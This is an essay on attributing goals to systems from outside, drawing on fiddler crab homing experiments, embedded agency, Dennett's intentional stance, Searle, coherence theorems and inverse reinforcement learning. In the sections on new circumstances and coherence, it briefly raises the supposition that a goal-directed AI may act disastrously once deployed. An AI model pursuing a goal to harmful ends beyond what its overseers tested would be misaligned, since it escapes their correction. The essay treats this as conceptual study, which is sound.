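# Attributing goals to agents from outside: observer-relative accounts and embedded agency

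## What it means to attribute a goal from outside

To attribute a goal to a system from outside is to say what it is trying to bring about, based on its behavior and without first examining its internal workings. People constantly do this with one another, and with animals and machines. Philosophers of mind ask what, if anything, makes such an attribution true. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical accounts of what an agent is and how it should reason, also want to know how short the description can be, and whether describing agents this way avoids the difficulties an agent faces when it reasons about a world that includes itself.

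Fiddler crabs, a good first case, live in burrows on tidal flats and come out at low tide to feed. In *Homing in fiddler crabs*, Zeil observed crabs that normally stayed within about a metre of the burrow and dashed straight back when frightened. The outward trips are much less regular. In the Atlantic sand fiddler crab, they range from straight out-and-back lines to arcs of more than 180 degrees around the burrow, according to *Spatiotemporal structure of foraging and path integration errors by fiddler crabs*.

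Suppose someone on a beach startles the same crab twenty times and records where each run started, its direction and its length. The crab is now feeding at a spot that isn't in her notebook. If it has fed on all sides of the burrow, averaging the old headings won't help her predict its next run. But if she has also written "it wants to reach the burrow", she can predict that it will run straight from the new spot to the hole. The attributed goal also lets her predict what the crab will do in situations unlike any she has recorded. She expects it to go around a plank laid across its path, and to search for the hole rather than wander off if she covers it.

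A careful reader of the notebook might notice that all the lines cross at one point and correctly predict the new run, but a rule about straight lines gives no reason to expect a detour or a search. Layne, Barnes and Duncan tried similar interventions in *Mechanisms of homing in the fiddler crab Uca rapax*. The crabs turned their bodies toward the burrow as accurately with a barrier in the way as without one. When the entrance was covered, they ran to the correct place and then searched.

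The observer still has to decide which goal to attribute. "It wants to get home" describes the crab better than "it wants to get under cover", although both fit most of the runs. Murakami, Tomaru and Gunji (2017) point out in *Interaction between path integration and visual orientation during the homing run* that startled crabs head for their own burrows even when another crab's burrow is closer.

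### The agent and the line around it

The crab is the agent, a system that someone describes as choosing actions to pursue a goal. The person with the notebook is the observer, though an observer can also be a program or the agent itself. Once the observer has drawn a boundary around the crab, the crab's environment is everything it acts on and receives information from, including the sand, the hole, the other crabs and the person watching.

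A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does, or how likely each action is, after each possible history of inputs. In symbols, it is a function $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. A policy written out as a table would be enormous. Even if the crab could see only ten different things at any moment, the table would need a row for each of the 100,000 possible histories five moments long.

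A utility function gives each outcome or history a number, with higher numbers for the preferred ones. A crude one for the crab assigns 1 to every history that ends in its burrow and 0 to the rest. The observer can work out whichever rows of the table she needs from this function, a rough map of the beach, and the assumption that the crab picks its actions well. She needs the map and the assumption because the utility function alone doesn't predict which way the crab will move.

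The map and the goal are both abstractions, summaries that keep some information and discard the rest. "The crab is eighty centimetres north of its hole" summarises the beach, and "It wants to reach the burrow" summarises the crab.

The boundary matters most when the agent itself has to do the reasoning. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the game is a function that takes in button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

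In this dualistic model, agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions and observations. Its best-known mathematical form is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. It keeps a probability distribution over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers. Such an agent chooses by finding $\arg\max_a f(a)$, the action that scores highest under a function $f$ from actions to results, and the hard part is learning $f$.

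The other character, Emmy, is a robot inside the environment she is trying to change. A similar robot might, for example, sweep a workshop while drawing power through a cable lying across the floor. If it steps on the cable and pulls out the plug, it takes no further actions. By contrast, nothing Alexei does with the controller can switch Alexei off. In the dualistic model, the environment returns an observation after each action, and the agent then acts again, whatever it did before. A designer can imitate an unplugged robot by having the environment give no reward from then on, but the agent in the model keeps acting.

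The robot is an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it models and acts on. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. The cable illustrates the first and last of these properties. It is made of wire and plastic, like other things in the robot and the workshop, so the observer decides which of the two it belongs to.

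The crab is embedded too, like every animal and machine anyone has watched. When the observer describes it as an agent in an environment, she adds the clean separation between the two.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Researchers in agent foundations discussed how to attribute goals from outside in a series of 2020 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, adamShimi (2020) set out to "deconfuse" goal-directedness, meaning to make it clear enough to discuss without talking nonsense. One of his reasons was that an embedded agent, being inside the world, needs an imprecise map of it. A good account of goals might give the agent a compressed way to represent any system that has a goal, including itself, and might help draw the line between such systems and the rest of the world. In a comment under the post,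 John Wentworth went further and described an embedded agent as, roughly, a low-level system that abstracts into a goal-directed one and works across a wide range of environments.

Three claims lie close together here, and a reader can slide from one to the next without noticing:

1. An observer can describe the agent's goal with a summary smaller than the environment.
2. There is no further fact about the goal beyond what such descriptions capture.
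3. Describing goals in this way avoids the problems of embedded agency.

The small-summary claim can be true while the other two are false.

To check whether the crab has reached its goal, the observer only needs to know whether it is in its hole. An earlier post, *Locality of goals*, proposes measuring goals by how far from the system one must look to make such a check. If the goal is for a sensor to show 23, looking at the sensor is enough. If it is to keep the room at 23 °C, one has to look around the room, and if it is for nobody in the world to die of cancer, one has to look across the whole world. Even then, one can ignore nearly everything there. But to predict the crab's route, the observer also has to know about the plank, so a summary that is enough to state and check a goal may not be enough to predict how the system will reach it.

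Experiments on fiddler crabs raise a problem for the claim that there is no further fact. A foraging fiddler crab generally cannot see its burrow entrance, because its eyes are too close to the ground. It finds its way home by path integration, keeping a running sum of the directions and distances it has walked. This sum gives it a "home vector" pointing back to the start. Murakami and colleagues report that when experimenters shifted a feeding crab on a sliding sheet of sandpaper, it later ran straight in the direction, and for the distance, that would have taken it to its burrow if it had not been moved. Layne and colleagues found the same in their species. An observer who knows only that the crab wants to reach its burrow will predict this run incorrectly. She can repair the description by adding that the crab is mistaken about where the burrow is. But the home vector, which is inside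 the crab, determines what that mistake is and where the crab will end up.

Murakami and colleagues then gave the crabs a false entrance, a hole in a cork sheet that the researchers could pull across the mud. When the true entrance was also in view, none of 15 crabs ran to the false one. When the sheet hid the true entrance, 13 of 15 did. In a longer series, a crab was as likely as not to accept the false hole when it was about 49 millimetres from the true one, and no crab accepted it beyond 54. This limit of about five centimetres comes from how the crab combines path integration and vision, and we could not infer it from "it wants to get home".

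Someone who holds that there is no further fact can reply that the crab's run after the sandpaper and its choice between holes are also behaviour, so a fuller description from outside would cover them. This is fair, but it changes the claim. The observer actually has a short description, while the claim now depends on a complete description of what the crab would do in every possible situation, which might not be short.

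Suppose a sweeping robot stores the coordinates of its charging dock and steers by them. "It returns to the dock" is a short and accurate description from outside. An engineer who opens the robot's memory finds the stored coordinates, and if she changes them, the robot drives somewhere else. She has then learned something about the robot's goal that the outside description leaves out. On an agent-internal account, where a goal is something the agent itself represents or uses in producing its behaviour, those coordinates are the goal or a large part of it. On an observer-relative account, whether a system has a goal, and which one, depends partly on the observer's purposes, knowledge or choice of description. The usual starting point for the debate is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This example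 does not settle the debate for crabs or people, whose internal workings are harder to examine, but it shows that someone can accept the short description and still have something to learn about the goal.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) support the observer-relative view with the example of a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or only an end to hunger. They argue that measures based on behaviour and probes of internal states both have trouble telling a goal from a more finely specified version of it, and they conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This conclusion is about measurement, and they warn that failing to measure something is no evidence that it is absent, so the mouse may still have a preference that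 the maze cannot reveal.

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design the test environments, and if the agent maximises its utility perfectly and continues to do so in every new environment. The paper questions whether agents built on language models meet these conditions. It therefore looks for goal-relevant representations inside the model, and judges the agent's actions against its beliefs as well as the facts.

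Biologists have long faced both questions. Okasha, writing on goal-attributing statements in biology, distinguishes the mid-twentieth-century debate about the apparent goal-directedness of living things from the debate in cognitive ethology about whether non-human animals are capable of "goal-directed behavior". Someone can accept that a crab looks just as if it is heading home and still consider the second debate unresolved.

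### Describing an agent and deciding as one

The remaining claim, that describing goals from outside avoids the problems of embedded agency, fails because describing an agent is different from being one. The robot with the cable can illustrate four activities worth distinguishing.

Attributing a goal to a robot, such as keeping the floor clean, is different from predicting an action, such as turning left at the lathe. An observer can do either correctly without being able to do the other. An engineer with a copy of the motor commands can predict the turn without knowing its purpose, while a visitor who understands that the robot is there to clean may be unable to predict the turn.

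She recommends an action when she says that the robot should go round the cable. To do this she needs a decision theory, which is a rule for determining which action is rational given beliefs and a utility function, and she needs to know what would follow from each action. Knowing this is easy from outside: the floor stays dirty if the robot steps on the cable and gets clean if it goes round. She treats the workshop as a function that takes the robot's action as input, as Alexei treats his game, and sees which action gives the better result.

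The robot has to choose for itself, and nobody has given it a function with a slot to fill. Its deliberation is one of the processes in the workshop, and it will take only one of the actions it is considering. If it knows its own program well enough to work out which one, then asking what would happen if it took another means asking about something it can already rule out. Demski and Garrabrant attribute the apparent ease of such problems to the position of the person who poses them. Anyone who can try different agents in the same problem has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, which they call "most of the work". The observer made that division when she drew her boundary, but it doesn't help the robot choose.

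The observer can also be part of the system being described. In the crab experiments, the experimenter sat a metre and a half away and frightened the crab by getting up from the chair. This caused no problem because the experimenter's description couldn't affect the crab, and the experimenter could treat standing up as a fixed disturbance. But when the observer is the agent itself, or when the agent will hear the description and act on it, the description has to account for itself. In comments under adamShimi's post, Wentworth traces this problem to summarising. He sees the low-level world as a single web of causes with no self-reference, which appears only when someone living in that world compresses it to fit inside their head. A short description of goals could save a good deal of room there, as adamShimi hoped, but the robot would still have to work out what would happen if it stepped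 on the cable.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that there is still something to work out even if "what would happen if" is only a way of talking that agents have invented. They say that intelligent agents do something when they make decisions in the real world, and that calling the alternatives subjective does not explain what it is. Some formal reasoners that know their own source code take five dollars when offered a choice between five and ten, though people easily take the ten.

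## Dennett's intentional stance and whether the attributed goals are real

Daniel Dennett spent much of his career defending a version of the claim that there are no facts about a goal beyond what good outside descriptions capture. In his view beliefs and desires are still perfectly real, but an observer can find them only by trying to predict a system as though it had them. Some critics have suspected him of dodging the choice between realism and anti-realism.

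### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. She could start from the machine's physical state and trace the flow of energy through its circuits to work out the move. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would work in principle but take far too long.

She could instead follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. This is the design stance, and most people use it without noticing. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock, which anyone can predict by looking at the dial, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The method fails when the clock malfunctions. Predicting what the clock will do if someone pumps it full of liquid helium, for example, requires physics.

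By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program's design or the machine's physical state. A player's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expect the program to make it. This is the intentional stance. It assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so the prediction can fail if the program is badly written, even when no part breaks.

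In *True Believers*, an intentional prediction goes like this:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs.

Suppose a mouse sees a cat waiting at the left hole and cheese at the right one. Even an observer who has never watched a mouse in a maze will say that the mouse believes there is a cat on the left, wants to stay alive and eat, and will go right.

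Under Dennett's rule, the observer attributes to a system such as the mouse only the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation of how it arose, and that explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. The fiddler crab on the sandpaper fits this well, since its mistake about the burrow came from a correct record of its own walking.

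Predictions from the intentional stance are usually coarse. In chess they may leave half a dozen plausible moves, and with a stock trader they may show only that he won't buy utilities today. Dennett counts this as a strength, because the prediction doesn't depend on how the trader's brain or fingers carry out the decision, but it also explains nothing about them. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends another a message has assumed a reader clever enough to understand it. Dennett calls this a loan of intelligence, which she repays by explaining the reader in terms of mechanisms that need no intelligence of their own.

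### Whether a goal depends on who is looking

The 1971 essay describes a thing as an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to explain and predict it. One can set out the argument for this as follows:

1. A system has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and tells the observer something she could not otherwise have predicted.
2. What she could otherwise have predicted depends on what she knows and how much she can calculate.
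3. Observers differ in both respects.
4. So the same system can have goals for one observer and none for another.

Dennett requires the intentional stance to tell the observer something new because, if successful prediction were enough, everything would have goals. His example is the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and could then predict, correctly every time, that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

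If attributing a goal must tell the observer something new, it is hard to avoid concluding that whether the attribution is justified depends on the observer. An engineer who understands a thermostat learns nothing new from hearing that it wants the room at 20 °C, although her neighbour may. A sufficiently brilliant engineer might also learn nothing new from hearing about the goals of a space probe or a person.

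Dennett came to reject this conclusion, and admitted that he had sometimes invited it. In *True Believers* he says that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. This correction is sensible, but it makes the lectern a problem again, since the stance would work perfectly on it. Dennett needs a way to exclude the lectern without appealing to what anyone already knows. *True Believers* doesn't clearly provide one, but a paper he published ten years later does.

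### Patterns that are shorter than the data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) starts with frames of dots that he had a program print. Each frame had ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, so that it showed five black bars. The program also added random noise, more in some frames than in others.

Someone who wants to send a friend an exact copy of a frame can report the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Or she can send the rule for the bars and then the exceptions. For Dennett a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. For the bars, writing $L$ for length in bits, this means

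$$L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{exceptions}) < L(\text{every dot}).$$

If one in a hundred of the 900 dots has the wrong colour, an efficient code needs about 73 bits to list the exceptions to the rule. If one in four is wrong, it needs about 730, which still saves space if the rule is short. If half are wrong, the exceptions take the full 900 bits, and stating the rule only makes the description longer. Dennett's noisiest frame looked like pure static. He knew that the same program had printed it, but he did not think this was enough for the frame to contain a pattern.

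The description has to belong to a general system. The sender can't name the frame "F" and transmit a single letter, because a scheme with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long. But a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. Rewriting the dots as a string of digits in base sixteen hides the bars, but a shorter description still exists.

This gives Dennett a reason not to attribute goals to the lectern. "It stayed where it was" is about as short as a description can be, and adding that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world only makes it longer. This holds for every observer, even one who has never seen a lectern. For the crab, however, "It runs to its burrow", together with a map, replaces a whole notebook of headings and distances.

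Dennett calls his view a milder sort of realism because the patterns he counts as real can have exceptions. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot in a series using a simple rule that is often wrong. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong less often. Brown may say that his pattern is the real one, and Jones can reply that he makes just as much money with far less work. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real, and that which one to use depends on how serious mistakes are and how much calculation a person can do.

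He extends this to people. Brown and Jones might each have a good interpretation of what a woman called Ella believes and wants, agree about most of it, and still make opposite predictions about something as important as whether she will take her own life. If each has about the same record over many years, and neither can improve by studying his failures, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of them right about her real beliefs. This is a narrower form of observer-relativity than the one in the 1971 essay. Both patterns are there for anyone to find, and the observer's purposes decide which to rely on. (Someone had also decided beforehand to record dots rather than, say, the thickness of the ink.)

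The test is easy to pass, and philosophers still disagree about it. In *Is any pattern nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) asks whether every pattern is real. Other researchers have tried to formulate the comparison between goals and mechanisms so that a program can calculate it.

The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor set a stricter test than Dennett's. He held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from a matching pattern in the brain, written in a "language of thought". Dennett replied with another set of frames, in which he scattered black dots around five centres to form bars with blurred edges. A program then repeatedly chose a small window at random and turned every dot in it to the majority colour. The bars ended up with fairly sharp edges, although no step in the process contained a rule about edges. Similarly, behaviour could fit a description in terms of beliefs neatly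 without a matching pattern in the brain producing it. Dennett still thought that some version of the language-of-thought idea might well prove correct.

### The physicist who needs no goals

Robert Nozick raised an objection to Dennett involving Martians who understand us as well as a good engineer understands a thermostat. From the particles that make up brokers and buyers, they can calculate the Dow Jones index's closing value days in advance, without ever mentioning what anybody wants. This seems to imply that people have goals only for observers who can't make such calculations.

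Dennett asks what such a Martian would miss. The Martian predicts every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. The market would have carried on in the same way if the broker had dialled with the other hand or used different words, or if a different broker had placed the order. These and indefinitely many other substitutes have very little in common physically, but all of them are ways of ordering the shares.

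Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate what happens at every junction on the way, including a near-collision five miles from the house. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian. A listener in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could also calculate what the human's brain would do, and so foresee the prediction. Dennett replied that the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information about the traffic had produced a true sentence about the car.

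This reply doesn't establish everything Dennett might want. The Martian can also work out what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand, by running the physics again. He can do this correctly for any number of substitutes, but he has no reason to group them together. So Nozick is correct that a perfect physicist could predict us without attributing goals. But the pattern is still there even if someone can predict without it, just as the bars are still there when a sender with plenty of time transmits all 900 dots.

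*Real Patterns* gives a cleaner version of the case, using John Conway's Game of Life. The game has a grid of square cells, each of them on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off. This rule is the grid's complete physics. Nothing is hidden or random, so anyone patient enough can predict the grid's future without error.

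Moving shapes on the grid can form a general-purpose computer that plays chess against itself. A self-reproducing machine that includes such a computer would take up about ten trillion cells, by one estimate. To predict the next move by applying the rule, an onlooker has to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. If she realises that the shapes are playing chess, she can instead look for White's best move in her head. Her prediction may fail, because the chess program may be poor or stray debris may wreck the machine. Dennett compares this with predicting that someone will duck when you throw a brick at him. You could in principle trace the light to his eye and the signals along his nerves, but you would never finish in time.

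### What a thermostat's beliefs are about

This leaves open what a system's beliefs and goals are about. In *True Believers*, Dennett approaches the question through the thermostat, which he calls about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention. For the sake of argument, he grants it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is off.

Even this attributes too much to the device. An engineer could connect it to a float and a valve to control the water level in a tank, or make it regulate the speed of a train. Nothing in the device concerns heat or boilers. Without its connections, it can believe only that some A is too F, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K, where the letters stand for nothing in particular.

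Suppose the engineer gives the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. She gives it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It begins to choose its own fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives its inner states more functions and rules out some of the other jobs that the old thermostat could have done equally well, so it would be very hard to make this machine run a train.

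Dennett describes this more formally as a shrinking set of interpretations. The original device fits any system with a quantity that can be too high or too low. The improved one fits far fewer, and eventually only one interpretation is left for practical purposes, though never in principle. At that stage we say the machine has beliefs about heat and about this room, though there is no particular moment at which it began to have them. Its beliefs are about this boiler, rather than an identical one elsewhere, only because somebody fastened it to this one.

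Dennett starts by asking only whether the intentional stance works on a system, but his account ends up constraining the system's internal structure, because he holds that only a complicated and well-organised mechanism could behave flexibly enough for the stance to work. On his account, we first find that the stance works on something, and then interpret some of its inner states as representations because of how they guide its behaviour. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table, is a standard challenge to the assumption that intelligent behaviour requires intelligent internal processing.

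*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that a goal attribution must group cases that no single mechanism explains, a condition the simple thermostat would probably fail. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by different senses. It is not credible that one physiological explanation covers exactly those cases, and only "it wants food" groups them. In the simple thermostat, a single mechanism already explains everything that the supposed desire would explain.

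### Searle and borrowed meaning

John Searle would say that adding more connections misses the point. He distinguishes three things people mean when they say that something has beliefs or goals, or is about something else. A woman who wants a cup of tea has intrinsic intentionality, because her wanting is about tea whatever anyone else thinks of it. If she says that the kettle "wants" descaling, she is speaking as if it had a desire, but it has none. When she writes "tea" on a shopping list, the word does mean tea, but only because people use it that way. Searle calls this last kind of intentionality observer-relative, and other philosophers call it derived. Words and tools have it, and accepting this doesn't commit anyone to an observer-relative account of the woman's own goals.

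Searle holds that successfully predicting the behavior of a kettle, a thermostat or a chess computer can never give it a desire of its own.

Dennett denies that anything, including people, has intrinsic intentionality. His argument starts with a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. Somebody moves it to Panama, where for some years the government minted a quarter-balboa that such machines could not distinguish from an American quarter. When a customer inserts a quarter-balboa, the machine enters the same internal state that a quarter used to cause. Dennett asks whether this state still means "quarter" and is therefore mistaken, or now means "quarter-balboa" and is correct. He answers that it depends on what the new owners chose the machine for, and that the question has no answer if the machine arrived by accident and nobody has chosen it for anything.

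Searle can accept all this about a drinks machine. Dennett asks him to imagine a person who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect her capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and bargain with other robots. After a century or two, it may be pursuing projects she would have hated. According to Searle, its goals are still only as-if or borrowed from her. But on Richard Dawkins's account, natural selection built human bodies as survival machines for genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are borrowed because it exists to serve something else, then ours are borrowed too, from genes that have no minds.

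Dennett's argument works better as a challenge to Searle than as a refutation. Searle thinks that a mind depends on what a brain can do, so he can reply that the brain's origin is irrelevant. But Dennett can fairly ask what makes a person's state mean one thing rather than another, if not her history, her surroundings or how she uses it. Defenders of intrinsic intentionality reply that there is always an answer for people, even when nobody could discover it. Dennett finds no more reason to believe this about people than about the drinks machine, and this is the central disagreement between them.

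### Goals in biology

Biologists attribute goals in a way that doesn't fit neatly on either side. Okasha notes that they often treat evolved organisms as rational agents. For example, a biologist might say that a female rat kills her malformed offspring because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Okasha asks whether such statements are literally true and, if they aren't, whether biologists should drop them as anthropomorphic or keep them as a useful heuristic.

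Dennett's test would count the rat's "policy" as a real pattern if the description is short and works, but that leaves open whose goal it is. In an example that Okasha takes from the philosopher Larry Wright, freshwater plankton move up and down every day as the light changes. Experiments with lamps can show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Okasha thinks the habit probably evolved because of some benefit that correlates with the light level, such as avoiding predators. Treating a certain level of light as the goal is therefore more useful for predicting what the plankton will do under a lamp, while treating predator avoidance as the goal is more useful for explaining why the habit has lasted for so many generations.

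Okasha also discusses an older dispute between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program guides it towards an endpoint. Nagel preferred to look at behaviour, at whether a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and whether it corrects for disturbances on the way. He added a condition to exclude cases such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. One of his objections to Mayr was that we can't observe the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else.

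Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how we recognise a goal-directed process is a different question from what makes it one. The same distinction matters for Dennett. A defender of Mayr could agree that prediction is how we find out about goals, but Dennett also claims that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. No amount of successful prediction can establish that further claim. Any support for it comes from cases like the drinks machine, where Dennett looks for some further fact and finds none.

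### New circumstances

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has raised a more practical objection. People who worry about advanced AI often argue that a system may do something new and disastrous once deployed, because it has a goal. If having a goal means only that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour well, then all the evidence for the goal comes from situations in which no disaster occurred. Shah asks why anyone should expect the predictions to keep working in a situation where one does.

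The obvious reply is that goals often do carry over. Dennett gave an example in 1971 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted laws connecting stimuli with bodily movements. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food, and somebody moves the bar an inch further away. A law about movements predicts that the mouse will take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food will expect it to take a fifth step.

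Shah can agree about the mouse and still ask why it takes the fifth step. Dennett's quick answer, which he admits is uninformative, is that evolution has designed animals to do what they ought to do. The answer is also limited, because *Intentional Systems* says only that natural selection will have fitted creatures to some of the more common events in their surroundings, and sliding sandpaper isn't one of them. Dennett also points out that an intentional prediction doesn't rely on any particular picture of how a system works, so an observer can't infer the mechanism from successful predictions.

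The best available answer to Shah is to accept most of this, but to count an attributed goal as a good description only if it also predicts what the system does in untested conditions. The grounds for expecting those predictions to hold must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of what selection or training rewarded, or an examination of the mechanism. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* similarly treats goal-directedness as a matter of how a system would behave across a range of situations, and allows that checking this probably requires knowledge of its internal structure.

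Suppose a sweeping robot has returned a hundred times to its charging dock in one corner of a workshop, and someone then moves the dock across the room. "It wants to reach the dock" and "it wants to reach that corner" both fit all hundred trips. The robot will now go to the old corner if it steers by stored coordinates, or to the dock's new location if it steers by a signal from the dock.

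## Why some goal can be fitted to any behaviour

Moving the dock would distinguish between the two goals that fitted the sweeping robot's hundred trips, but many other goals fitted those trips too. An observer can write a utility function to fit any behaviour, including behaviour that nobody would ordinarily call goal-directed. If she writes it for the robot's whole policy, no experiment will count against it.

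### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah explains how in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Suppose the observer knows a robot's entire policy $\pi$, so that for any history $h$ she knows which action comes next. She defines

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot gets the maximum score of 1 at every step, so it maximises $U$. She can construct such a $U$ for a robot that only twitches, one that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", or one that follows a table filled in at random. Shah gives all three as examples of systems that are not goal-directed in any ordinary sense.

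An observer who has seen only one run can use a simpler version. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research group AI Impacts describes a utility function that ranks the actual history above every other. She can assign that history a utility of 1 and all others 0, which makes whatever the robot did the best thing it could have done.

The step-by-step version adds up points, so it can fail when a robot could get more of them by lasting longer. The robot that steps on its own power cable gets one point per step until the plug comes out. If it broke the rule once and went round the cable, it would lose one point and gain many more afterwards. To make stepping on the cable optimal, the observer has to score whole histories, giving 1 to those in which every action matches the policy and 0 to the others.

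Shah was answering an argument about advanced AI. According to this argument, an agent with incoherent preferences will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another available to it, whatever it wants. A very intelligent agent would notice and correct this, so people should expect it to look like a maximiser of expected utility, and many people think such maximisers are dangerous. The argument is based on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. If the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy a condition called independence, it chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

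Shah accepts the theorem but denies that it implies the agent has a goal. Every policy maximises some utility function over histories, so knowing that an agent maximises one doesn't help predict what it will do. He grants that nobody would build a highly intelligent machine that only twitches, but this is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the theorem. His argument concerns only what the theorem logically implies, so it leaves open whether pressure towards coherence makes goal-directed behaviour more likely.

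### What coherence rules out

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Shah and asks what would give the theorem content. He considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She ends up where she started, $150 poorer. Her choices are incoherent if her preferences are about which city she is in, but they can be coherent if her preferences are about whole journeys, because she may just like travelling in circles.

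So to find fault with the traveller, we have to restrict what her preferences can be about. One obvious restriction is to states of the world at a single moment, but this rules out some sensible goals. A writer may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and in a later year there may be no record of whether anyone read it in the earlier ones. A musician may want to play a song from beginning to end, and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest.

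Even this restriction isn't enough, because the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. She is older and remembers the trip. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later is also coherent if having refused once matters enough to him. We ignore this possibility because we don't think people care about such things. An observer who sees only actions can also invent beliefs that would have made them sensible.

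Ngo concludes that coherence constrains behaviour only after someone has sorted outcomes by the features people consider important. The constraint then comes mostly from the judgement about what is important, so he prefers to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective.

One reply is to treat two histories as the same outcome if no process that designs or selects agents is likely to distinguish them. Nobody trains robots to twitch in one exact random order, so histories that differ only in that order count as the same outcome, and no utility function can rank one above another. This makes the claim about coherence meaningful, but the claim now depends on facts about designers and selection, as does Shah's remark about building twitching machines.

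### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Engineers face a practical version of the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a program learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The utility of a history is then usually the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

$$U = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

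Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, hoping that it would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists discover what a natural system is optimising. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and still found a large set of reward functions that would make it optimal.

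Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh give three reasons why more than one reward can fit the same behaviour in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Two substantively different rewards can also make the same behaviour optimal in the environment where the observer is watching.

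Rescaling a reward is harmless because it leaves the agent's preferences in the same order. Constant rewards are easy to exclude, but the algorithm must include a rule that does so. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, calls the reward that is zero everywhere a silly but always available solution. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that most clearly separated the observed policy from worse ones, and added a penalty that favoured simpler rewards. They presented this as a natural heuristic for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour.

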